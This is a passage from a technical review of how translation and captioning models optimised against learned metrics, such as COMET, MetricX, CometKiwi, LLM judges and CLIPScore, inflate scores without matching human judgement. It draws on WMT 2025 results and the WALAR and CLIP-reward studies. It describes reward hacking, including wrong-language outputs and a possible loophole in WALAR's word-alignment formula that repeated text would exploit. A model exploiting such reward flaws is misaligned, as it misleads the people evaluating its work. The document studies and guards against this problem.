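where $Q$ is quality, $C$ is an error common to all the metrics and $E_k$ is an error peculiar to metric $k$. Suppose that all three are normal and independent, that $Q$ has variance 1, and that the total error also has variance 1, of which a share $c$ is common. If $m_n$ is now the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws (about 2.59 for 128), then picking the best of $n$ candidates by metric 1 gives

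$$\mathbb{E}[Q]=\frac{m_n}{\sqrt 2},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S_2]=(1+c)\,\frac{m_n}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The gain measured by a second metric is therefore $1+c$ times the real gain in quality. If the two metrics have no error in common, the second measures the gain correctly on average. If they share half their error, it gives one and a half times the real gain, and if they share all of it, it is as biased as the metric used to choose the translations.

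The real share is hard to measure, but Pombal and colleagues found signs that it is large. In their English-to-Chinese experiment, choosing translations with COMET also improved scores on COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8 and BLEURT fell slightly. Choosing with BLEURT improved scores on the same three metrics. In the other three translation directions, every pair of neural metrics agreed on whether MBR decoding had helped.

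The same problem appeared among language models used as judges. For Chinese to English, choosing translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly improved the score from another judge, InstructScore. The COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8, which a developer using only the two judges would have missed.

The WMT 2024 competition provided human ratings to test this against. One entry, a version of the Tower translation model, had chosen its translations by MBR decoding with COMET. It came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not in the human ranking. Pombal and colleagues measured how well various metrics reproduced the human comparisons between this entry and its competitors, using a score that also accounts for how confident each comparison was. COMET, which the entry had optimised, scored 0.828. MetricX and COMETKiwi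 each scored 0.822, and xCOMET and an average of several metrics each scored 0.820, so switching to any of these gave no improvement.

The proposed statistical correction, MINTADJUST, learns to predict COMET from the other metrics on translations that were not chosen by metric, then uses the prediction in place of the inflated COMET score. Over all comparisons it also scored 0.828. When the competitors were strong systems, it scored 0.685 compared with COMET's 0.678, a tiny gain. It needs no human ratings, but the other metrics it relies on may be inflated too.

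### A fluent translation with the wrong meaning

Kovacs and colleagues illustrate the gap with a seller's message. One translation reads fluently but wrongly says the item is out of stock.

This kind of mistake is hard for a metric to penalise properly. Sellers often write that something is out of stock, so the sentence is natural and fits the topic. Nothing is missing or repeated, and someone reading only the translation would have no reason to doubt it. MBR decoding may offer little protection, because if several of the 128 samples misread the source in the same way, they raise each other's scores. The synthetic examples in MetricX-24's training data don't cover this case, because the translation is complete and on topic.

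MQM separates accuracy errors, such as mistranslation, from fluency errors, such as bad grammar. A metric can detect many fluency errors from the translation alone, but detecting a wrong meaning requires comparing the translation with the source or a reference. If a metric is better at detecting fluency errors, choosing the best of 128 translations by its score will favour those that read well, including some that are wrong.

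Fernandes and colleagues' error counts show that the trade-off isn't inevitable. For English to German, their tuned reranker produced far fewer errors of register, such as an informal "you" where the text needed a formal one, but more wrong words. For English to Russian, it roughly halved the number of wrong words with almost no increase in other errors. The Russian translations had far more serious errors to begin with, so selection had more to remove.

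### Averaging ranks

Kovacs and colleagues' repair was to choose with many metrics at once. Each metric ranks all the candidates, and the method picks the candidate with the best average rank:

$$h^*=\underset{h\in\mathcal H}{\arg\min}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{rank}_k(h),$$

where $K$ is the number of metrics and rank 1 is best. Ranks avoid the problem that metrics use different scales. An average of raw scores would give most weight to whichever metric varied most.

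The human raters judged the translations chosen this way to be better than those from greedy decoding. No single metric had generally achieved this. The likely reason is that a translation overrated by one metric scores badly on the others, which is also why combined rewards stopped BLEURT's universal translation. Suppose a bad translation ranks 1st on one of three metrics but 100th on the other two. Its average rank is 67, so it loses to a good translation that ranks 5th, 8th and 10th, with an average of about 8.

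In the toy model, averaging over $K$ metrics shrinks each metric's own error but leaves the common error intact. The expected quality of the chosen candidate becomes

$$\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+c+(1-c)/K}}.$$

This formula averages scores instead of ranks, but the two behave similarly when all the metrics have the same scale. The table gives the result for 128 candidates, with quality in standard deviations above a randomly drawn candidate.

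| Share of error common to all metrics | One metric | Ten metrics | Unlimited metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Half | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

When similar metrics share half their error, combining ten of them works nearly as well as combining any larger number. Adding a different kind of metric would help more than adding another one similar to COMET, provided it isn't much less accurate.

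Rank averaging can also select a translation that one metric ranks last. If nine metrics rank a translation first and the tenth ranks it last of 128, its average rank is 13.7, which may still be good enough to win. The tenth metric might be the only one that detects a mistranslated number. This limits what a team can gain by retraining one metric in an ensemble on synthetic errors, because the other metrics can outweigh the repaired one. A separate check that can reject a candidate outright, like the language detector that Liu and colleagues added to their reward, avoids this problem.

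Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, found an error that an ensemble of neural metrics would miss. They used COMETKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 language models. For English to Icelandic, a language with much less training data than major languages, scores on every neural metric they tried kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but BLEU and chrF++ scores fell sharply for all but the largest model.

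The cause was text in the wrong language. In one example, a single sample was garbled Icelandic with a COMETKiwi score of 0.30. The best of 256 samples switched into Chinese halfway through and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. Xcomet, MetricX and COMET missed such errors even with human references for comparison. Averaging their ranks would not have helped, because they all erred in the same direction. A metric that counts the characters a translation shares with the reference would have caught the problem, but on most texts it is a poorer guide to quality than the metrics it would have to override.

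### Why earlier raters preferred MBR translations

Kovacs and colleagues' result seems to contradict *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, in which professional translators rated translations chosen by BLEURT significantly above those from beam search. The translations chosen by BLEURT also differed more in wording from the beam search output than those chosen by word overlap, and the translation model assigned them lower probabilities. Both studies used professional-style error marking, so the rating scheme probably doesn't explain the difference between their results.

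The strength of the translation model is a better candidate explanation. The 2021 study used a conventional translation model, while Gemini 1.0 Pro is a large language model whose greedy output is already good. Fernandes and colleagues' ratings fit this explanation. With the small models, MBR decoding with COMET was significantly better than beam search in both language pairs. With the large models there was no significant difference, and for English to German the professional annotators found more major errors with MBR decoding (161) than with beam search (139).

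The toy model shows why a stronger system could gain so much less. If greedy decoding is one standard deviation better than a random sample, choosing among 128 candidates by a single metric gives an advantage of 0.83 over greedy decoding under the original settings. Halving the spread of quality among the candidates, as might happen when a model rarely makes bad mistakes, reduces that advantage to 0.08 if the metric's errors stay the same size. If the errors are also 50% larger, the chosen translation is worse than the greedy one.

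An average of ten metrics that share half their error would still be ahead by 0.23. This matches Kovacs and colleagues' ratings, in which single metrics gave no general gain and some did harm, but the ensemble helped. The numbers depend on the assumption about greedy decoding, so they make the explanation plausible but don't prove it.

Tan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on the other side. Four bilingual annotators rated English-to-Japanese translations from five sizes of Qwen2.5, using ESA scores from 0 to 100. The results below compare the best of 1,024 samples with one sample.

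| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

These choices were all based on a single QE metric, and quality improved at every size. BLEU and chrF++ peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly, so someone relying on them would have stopped adding candidates too early. Disagreement between metrics therefore doesn't always mean the neural ones are wrong.

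But the baseline is one random sample, not greedy decoding. Random sampling sometimes picks an improbable word that ruins a sentence, and part of the gain probably comes from discarding those sentences. Greedy decoding avoids many of them without a metric. The gain for the two largest models was also only five or six points, on 50 segments per model. Tan and colleagues show that COMETKiwi can tell good Japanese samples from bad ones, which is consistent with Kovacs and colleagues' results. It is still unclear whether COMETKiwi can improve on the greedy output of a 72-billion-parameter model.

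### Newer models and other ways to choose

Better translation systems make the choice harder, because the candidates are closer in quality. Wu and colleagues measured this on human-rated translations from WMT 2025. For each of about 200 source texts per language pair, they took eight translations by different systems and checked whether a metric ranked the best one first. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The largest MetricX-24 was right 18.2% of the time for English to Chinese and 17.5% for English to Russian. The largest COMETKiwi was right 14.1% of the time for English to Chinese.

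This test differs from Kovacs and colleagues' experiment because the translations came from different systems instead of one model, and some of the teams had probably used similar metrics to build their systems. Even so, a metric this close to chance on strong translations is unlikely to improve much on greedy decoding.

Language models that compared the translations two at a time did better. GPT-5.4 found the best Chinese translation in 22.2% of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found the best Russian one in 37.0%. The models' verdicts sometimes depended on which translation came first, so Wu and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. Reversing the order changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's verdict in 10% to 14% of pairs, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's in about half.

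Soetedjo and colleagues keep a single metric and try to remove its errors. MBR decoding produces a matrix $M$ in which entry $m_{ij}$ is the score of candidate $i$ against pseudo-reference $j$. They standardise the matrix, decompose it as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$ and keep only the $k$ largest singular values, assuming that real agreement between translations forms a simple pattern while the metric's errors look like noise. They then choose the candidate with the highest row average, as in standard MBR decoding. They report substantial gains on a range of other metrics when the utility metric is neural, but less success when it compares surface wording.

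This could remove errors that depend on a particular pair of translations, but it is less suited to correcting a metric's blind spots. If a metric overrates a candidate by the same amount $b$ against every pseudo-reference, it adds $b$ to the candidate's whole row. This pattern is as simple as that of a real difference in quality, so the decomposition cannot separate the two. The experiments used a translation model with only 418 million parameters and no human raters, so it is unclear whether the gains are real improvements.

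Human ratings of Wu and colleagues' WMT 2026 entry would test selection with a current model more directly. They generated eight candidates with Gemini 3.5 Flash and eight with GPT-5.4, then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose the winner. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which language models favoured outputs from their own family, so a preference for Gemini's translations in that choice could be another form of metric bias.

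## WMT 2025: first in the automatic ranking, lower with human judges

The Chinese company Tencent entered Shy-hunyuan-MT ("Shy") in the WMT 2025 translation competition. An automatic ranking based on five metrics put it first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. People then rated translations in 16 of the pairs, and Shy had the best score of any machine system in only one of them, English to Korean. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) suspect that the gap comes from Shy's training, which rewarded it for scoring well on metrics closely related to those in the ranking.

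### An average of five metrics

The organisers call their automatic ranking AutoRank. They had 60 systems to evaluate, 36 from participating teams and 24 that they had added themselves, and could not afford human ratings for all of them. They therefore used AutoRank to choose which systems the raters would see. In each language pair, they took the eight highest-ranked systems from the "constrained" track, which was for openly licensed models with at most 20 billion parameters. They then added the highest-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18.

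Three of the five metrics were trained on human ratings. CometKiwi-XL is a QE metric, while MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL also used a human reference. The other two are general language models, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, used as judges. Both scored quality in the style of ESA, without a reference, using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. The prompt names the target language because QE metrics can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language.

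The five metrics use different scales. If $x_s^{(m)}$ is the average score of system $s$ on metric $m$, AutoRank converts it to

$$z_s^{(m)}=\frac{x_s^{(m)}-\operatorname{median}\bigl(x^{(m)}\bigr)}{\max\bigl(x^{(m)}\bigr)-Q_{25}\bigl(x^{(m)}\bigr)},$$

where $Q_{25}$ is the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. A few terrible systems barely move the median or $Q_{25}$, so they can't squeeze the good systems together at the top of the scale. AutoRank then averages the five values with equal weight and stretches the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems.

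The organisers included the LLM judges partly to reduce the bias towards systems that rerank their translations with metrics. But some teams had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a training reward. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, published before the human results, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that this could inflate scores. They also warned that averaging several learned metrics offers limited protection, because the metrics correlate highly with each other.

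### Tencent's reward

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how they built the system. They started from Tencent's 7-billion-parameter language model Hunyuan-7B, continued its training on large translation corpora and fine-tuned it on WMT data from 2015 to 2024. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r=0.2\cdot\text{BLEU}+0.4\cdot\text{XCOMET}+0.4\cdot\text{DeepSeek}.$$

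According to the organisers, the last term was a GEMBA score from the language model DeepSeek-V3, and the xCOMET model was the larger version of the one in AutoRank. Four-fifths of the reward therefore came from metrics related to three of the five in AutoRank.

The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of translations for each source text, and GRPO compares each translation's reward with the rest of the group:

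$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then uses $A_i$ the way REINFORCE uses the score relative to a baseline. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its fine-tuned starting point.

For each text, the translation model produced five candidates at different levels of randomness. A second model, also trained with GRPO on the same reward, then either picked one of them or wrote a new translation based on all five.

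Zheng and colleagues write that Shy achieved an AutoRank of 1.0 in all 31 language pairs, but their table lists 11.5 for Bhojpuri. The table also lists Shy's chrF++ score in Bhojpuri as 40.6, whereas in the preliminary ranking Shy scored 28.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.6. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* reported Shy's first place in 30 of 31 language pairs as the competition's result.

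### What the human raters found

Most raters used ESA, which runs from 0 to 100. Those rating English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese used MQM, where scores closer to zero are better. The table shows Shy's results. A rank such as 2–4 means the ratings don't reliably separate the system from its neighbours. The ranks include the human translation where there was one.

| Language pair | Shy's rank | Shy's score | Best machine score |
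|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean (MQM) | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.5 (Shy) |
| English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and GemTrans) |
| English to Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 2–3 | 91.8 | 92.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| English to Serbian | 2–4 | 92.2 | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
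| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | 3–7 | −6.1 | −4.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Czech to German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Maasai | 6 | 4.8 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
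| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English to Bhojpuri | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Kocmi and colleagues say Shy performed considerably worse than the top-rated systems. This is true of Icelandic, Estonian and the last two rows, but in eight of the 14 pairs with ESA scores, Shy was within four points of the best machine. It was also the best constrained system in ten pairs. The human scores therefore support the metrics' high rating of Shy as a strong system for its size, but not its first place overall.

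Bhojpuri is the exception in both rankings. The organisers did not know whether learned metrics were reliable for Bhojpuri or Maasai, so AutoRank used only chrF++ for these two languages. In Bhojpuri, chrF++ correctly placed Shy far down the ranking. In Maasai it put Shy first, but hardly any Maasai translations were usable, and even the human translation scored only 9.6.

### Which metrics failed?

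For Egyptian Arabic, AutoRank put Shy first, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. The three raters' scores had a correlation of 0.96, so this is a good case for finding out which metrics were wrong. The table compares Shy with GPT-4.1, the machine system the raters scored highest. The scores come from the preliminary ranking, and the scaled values come from applying AutoRank's formula to them.

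| Metric | Shy | GPT-4.1 | Shy, scaled | GPT-4.1, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | −5.7 | −7.8 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 78.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.1 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.27 |

All three metrics trained on human ratings scored Shy above GPT-4.1, while both LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, did the reverse. GPT-4.1 could have favoured its own translations, but it scored Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly higher. It was also the only one of the five metrics whose five highest-scoring systems were the five machine systems that human raters put on top, though it still gave Shy 75 out of 100. Command A gave its highest score to Algharb, an Alibaba system that also got 3.2 from the raters.

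MetricX-24 was trained on synthetic bad translations, and xCOMET on synthetic hallucinations. Shy's top average score alone doesn't show that these repairs failed, since any of the five metrics could have caused it. The breakdown shows that both metrics overrated Shy in this language pair, though MetricX-24 did so less than CometKiwi. None of their synthetic examples was designed for the likely fault, which was using the wrong variety of Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task asked for. The trained metrics don't take the name of the target dialect as an input. Two of them did compare the translations with an Egyptian reference, but that evidently wasn't enough.

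Kovacs and colleagues' method of averaging ranks would not have helped, because the metrics had the same error, as they did with the mostly Chinese "Icelandic" translations. In this language pair, Shy was first or joint first on three metrics and seventh on the other two, which still gives it the best average rank, followed by Algharb.

However, this mistake did not require anyone to optimise against the metrics. The raters gave 2.0 to AyaExpanse-8B, a general model that the organisers ran without modification. The near-zero scores also depend on the task, because many Egyptian readers could understand a good translation into Modern Standard Arabic.

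For English to Czech, where dialect was not an issue, the metrics split in the same way. All three trained metrics ranked Shy first, while each judge ranked other systems above it. Human raters placed Shy second, 1.6 points behind Gemini. The GPT-4.1 judge also ranked Gemini first, but it appeared to favour GPT-4.1's own translations, ranking them second when human raters placed them seventh to ninth.

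### Did optimisation do harm?

Zheng and colleagues report scores only for the finished system. Without human ratings of the same model before reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether this training improved Shy less than the metrics suggested or made it worse.

Two other systems in the ranking allow a better comparison. The organisers ran Command A with a standard prompt. Another entry, CommandA-WMT, was the same model after preference training, with MBR decoding among the techniques for choosing its output. Human raters scored both versions in seven language pairs, not counting Maasai.

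| Language pair | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
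| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all seven pairs and the human score in five, though the differences for Italian and Korean are too small to be reliable. In Egyptian Arabic the human score fell by more than half. The two versions differ in several ways, so selection by metric may not explain all of these changes. Even so, the pattern resembles the toy example from the first section, in which optimisation usually helps but does serious damage where the metric has a blind spot.

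Systems that use metrics can also win with human judges. Human judges ranked Algharb first for English to Chinese, despite its AutoRank of 4.2. *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoding method for Algharb that combines MBR with word alignment.

### Other explanations for the gap

Human ratings are noisy, so Shy could have ranked lower by chance. When different raters scored the same texts, their scores correlated at only 0.23 for Chinese, 0.28 for Japanese and 0.36 for Russian. For Czech to German and English to Czech, one person did all the rating. Noise can easily reorder systems that are close together, as Shy and Algharb were in Chinese, but it doesn't easily explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs with different raters. In Icelandic, where the raters' correlation was 0.69, AutoRank put Shy ahead,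 at 1.0 to Gemini's 1.8, but human raters scored Gemini 14 points higher.

A re-rating of the Serbian translations supports the official result. Some of the original raters had missed obviously wrong words or marked correct passages as errors, so a researcher re-rated nine translations of each of 40 documents. Gemini was again clearly ahead, and Shy was about level with GPT-4.1 and the human translation. Claude 4 and a commercial translation service did notably worse than in the official ratings. Rater errors therefore affected parts of the ranking, but they were not the reason Shy lost first place.

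Raters also had information that the metrics lacked. The metrics scored segments of about 100 words one at a time, while raters saw each segment in its document. A system that translated paragraph by paragraph could therefore lose points with raters, but not with the metrics, for inconsistent terms or pronouns. Gemini translated 95% of its texts as whole documents. For speech, the metrics compared translations with an automatic transcript that contained errors, while raters could watch the video. A system that corrected a mistake in the transcript might therefore lose points only with the metrics. These differences could account for some of the smaller gaps. To measure their effect, the organisers would need people to rate isolated paragraphs as well.

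Metric bias is still the most likely reason for Shy's uniform first place. It explains why the three trained metrics ranked Shy first for both Arabic and Czech when the two judges did not. Kocmi and colleagues also saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking. But the evidence is circumstantial, because nobody trained a version of Shy on a different reward and had people rate both versions.

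### The 2026 conference

Kocmi's *WMT26 General MT shared task* (2026) announced that humans would rate every system, which also prevents errors in the other direction. Under the earlier rules, if AutoRank placed a system too low, raters never saw it, even if people would have liked it, and its AutoRank position became its official result.

To make this affordable, WMT planned to sample weaker systems less and less often as ratings came in. It also planned contrastive ratings, in which raters judge competing translations of a text against each other. Some source texts came with instructions, and ignoring them counted as an error. This is another error that metrics can miss if their only inputs are the source and the translation.

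*Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's newest translation models, includes results from the 2026 metrics competition. A table shows how closely some metrics agreed with human ratings in eight language pairs. Each metric's score averages one measure of agreement for single segments and another for whole systems.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Agreement with human ratings |
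|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.830 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.736 |
| xCOMET, larger | Yes | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi, 2022 version | No | 0.575 |

Surprisingly, chrF, which only counts shared characters, beat xCOMET and CometKiwi. One possible reason is that many teams now train on these two metrics or select translations with them, so a high score is weaker evidence of quality than it used to be. The references for 2026 may also have helped chrF. According to WMT, they were machine translations that people had corrected or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed. Such references probably share more wording with the competing translations than a fresh human translation would. The references can't explain why CometKiwi did so much worse than Gemini, since neither used them.

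### What Tencent reports about Hy-MT3

*Hy-MT3* does not describe how Tencent trained the new models or name any reward. Most of its results rely on TransRubric, a judge Tencent developed. In TransRubric, a language model looks for particular types of error, such as omissions and wrong terminology, then gives a score from 0 to 100. Tencent says it needed such a method to measure progress and to "guide model development". If that guidance included training on TransRubric scores or using them to choose between model versions, the final scores are subject to metric bias.

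Some of the results suggest that TransRubric overrates the new model. On a set of difficult Chinese–English texts, the largest Hy-MT3 model scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor on TransRubric (88.9 against 81.4). On GEMBA, with a different company's language model as the judge, it gained only 1.0 point (89.8 against 88.8). On the WMT 2026 texts, it gained 12.6 points on TransRubric and 5.7 on GEMBA. These figures aren't proof, because GEMBA may be less sensitive to the omissions that Tencent worked to remove.

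TransRubric's top ranking also deserves some caution because the winning model is one of its own judges. TransRubric averages scores from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It gave its highest overall score to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in thinking mode, which came only fourth on GEMBA.

Tencent checked TransRubric against people on 651 translations between Chinese and English. TransRubric agreed with an expert standard on which of two translations was better in 59.9% of cases, compared with an average of 54.7% for ten professional annotators. Its scores also varied much less when it rated the same translation repeatedly. That is little reassurance about overoptimisation, because a consistent error is easier to exploit than an intermittent one. Tencent reports no human comparison of Hy-MT3 with other models for general translation, but people did rate its translations of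 video game text, where it scored 89.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.7.

### Blocking exploits in the reward

Shy's developers rewarded a weighted sum of metrics. Liu and colleagues instead designed their reward, WALAR, to block particular faults of MetricX-24.

The faults were the ones described earlier, such as good scores for translations in the wrong language or with invented additions. Reinforcement learning amplifies such faults because it compares outputs for the same sentence. The untrained 8-billion-parameter LLaMAX3 answered in the wrong language 7.7% of the time. If these errors were spread evenly, about 47% of groups of eight outputs would contain at least one. Whenever MetricX scores a wrong-language output above the correct ones in its group, the update makes the wrong language more likely. In practice the errors are concentrated in certain languages, where this would happen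 faster.

WALAR gives a translation $y$ of the source $x$ the reward

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language,}\\ \text{MetricX}(x,y)+20\,F(x,y') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $y'$ is the translation with any foreign passages masked, and $F$ is the word-alignment score. To compute it, an embedding model represents each word as a vector that depends on its context, and the program pairs up words with similar vectors. If $A$ is the set of pairs, $m$ the length of the source and $n$ the length of the translation, then

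$$P=\frac{|A|}{n},\qquad R=\frac{|A|}{m},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2|A|}{m+n}.$$

Invented words lower $P$ and omitted words lower $R$. If each word in a 30-word source has one partner in a 30-word translation, adding ten invented words to the translation lowers $F$ from 1 to 0.86 and the reward by 2.9 points, close to the weight of three minor errors in MQM. MetricX alone might hardly have penalised the addition.

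With LLaMAX3, the language check removed most wrong-language outputs, and word alignment then stopped the model from adding content. The full reward also improved two other models. The next table shows averages for translation to and from seven languages. For xCOMET and MetricX, any output in the wrong language received the worst possible score.

| Model | BLEU variant | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
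| LLaMAX3 8B | 17.3 | 65.0 | −7.4 |
| Fine-tuned on best of 32 | 18.8 | 67.3 | −6.7 |
| Trained with WALAR | 19.5 | 71.3 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.8 | 54.1 | −11.8 |
| Trained with WALAR | 14.3 | 57.9 | −10.4 |
| TranslateGemma 4B | 16.0 | 63.2 | −8.3 |
| Trained with WALAR | 17.0 | 66.1 | −6.8 |

The second row shows the result of optimising less strongly for the same reward. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned LLaMAX3 on the results. This achieved about 70% of reinforcement learning's gain in BLEU, but only 36% of its gains in xCOMET and MetricX. The additional gains from reinforcement learning were therefore proportionally much larger on the learned metrics than on BLEU. Better wording or remaining metric bias could explain this, but the human preferences reported earlier show that the improvement was at least partly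 real.

### Adding checks or retraining the metric

A separate check can catch errors that retraining cannot fix, such as the wrong-language outputs that MetricX-24 could not recognise because its input did not specify the requested language. In a retrained metric, other qualities of a translation can also offset the penalty for an error, whereas no amount of fluency can offset the −25 that WALAR gives when its language detector finds the wrong language.

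But a check covers only the fault it was written for, and it can introduce others, as word alignment did by rewarding words copied from the source. The formula for $F$ may have another weakness, because it counts pairs of words without requiring each word to have only one partner. If a model wrote a 30-word translation twice, every source word could match both copies. Then $|A|=60$, $m=30$ and $n=60$, so $F$ would be 1.33 instead of 1. This would add 6.7 points to the reward, which would rise overall unless MetricX penalised the repetition by more than that. The trained LLaMAX3 did not exploit this, since its outputs were about as long as the references, but a different model, or the same one trained for longer, might.

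Neither check would catch most errors that leave the words in place. A wrong year can still align with the correct one, and nearly every word may have a match in a sentence that wrongly says an item is out of stock. Catching these errors requires a metric that compares meanings more accurately, so retraining is the more promising repair for them. For Egyptian Arabic, a check could help only if its detector reliably distinguished the dialect from Modern Standard Arabic.

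The improvement from retraining a metric carries over to every later use, including evaluation, whereas WALAR leaves MetricX unchanged. Anyone who evaluates the trained models with MetricX therefore has to add the language check again, as Liu and colleagues did. They used the same detector in training and evaluation, so a wrong-language output that it misses would not show up in either the reward or the test scores.

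Developers can combine the two approaches. Outputs that exploit a reward would make more realistic training examples for the metric than text damaged by a script. Liu and colleagues kept MetricX fixed, so their experiments don't show how much of the added content retraining it would have prevented without the alignment score.

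## Image captions: a metric that rewarded ungrammatical word strings

Optimising against a metric can go wrong in much the same way outside translation. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, trained an image captioner to score well on CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption matches a picture. The captions gained detail but turned into ungrammatical strings of words. Cho and colleagues then used synthetic bad captions to build a grammar score, added it to the reward, and retrained the captioner. In their published examples the ungrammatical strings disappeared, but nobody measured grammar directly.

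### How CLIPScore works

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built the metric from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP contains two networks, one that turns an image into a vector $v$ and one that turns a caption into a vector $c$ in the same space. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero:

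$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max\bigl(\cos(c,v),\,0\bigr).$$

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scores to a range of roughly 0 to 1. The metric needs no human-written caption for comparison. It was not trained on human ratings, so it isn't strictly a learned metric, but its scores matched human ratings better than those of older metrics did. On a set of captions that experts had scored from 1 to 4, its rank correlation with the experts' scores was 0.512, compared with 0.439 for CIDEr, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with several human captions and gives more weight to rare ones.

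CLIP's training explains why CLIPScore pays so little attention to grammar. For image $i$ in a batch of $N$ images and their captions, training minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp\bigl(\cos(v_i,c_i)/T\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\bigl(\cos(v_i,c_j)/T\bigr)},$$

where $T$ is a scaling constant, and a second term does the same for each caption. To make this loss small, CLIP only has to match each image more closely to its own caption than to the captions of other images. The words "dog" and "plate" are usually enough to pick out a photo of a dog beside a plate, in whatever order they come. The batch contains no scrambled copy of the right caption for CLIP to reject.

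*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) tested whether CLIP scores a correct caption higher than reordered versions of it. On one set of captions it did so only 46% of the time, but fine-tuning with deliberately difficult wrong captions raised this to 86%. CLIP could therefore learn to use word order, but its original training had barely required this. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi, 2023) found that CLIPScore is also sensitive to how many times a caption mentions objects in the image, which may reward captioning models for repetition.

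### Training a captioner on CLIPScore

Cho and colleagues trained their captioner on human captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photos with five captions each. They then trained it with REINFORCE for 25 more passes through the data, using CLIPScore as the reward and the score of the greedy caption as the baseline.

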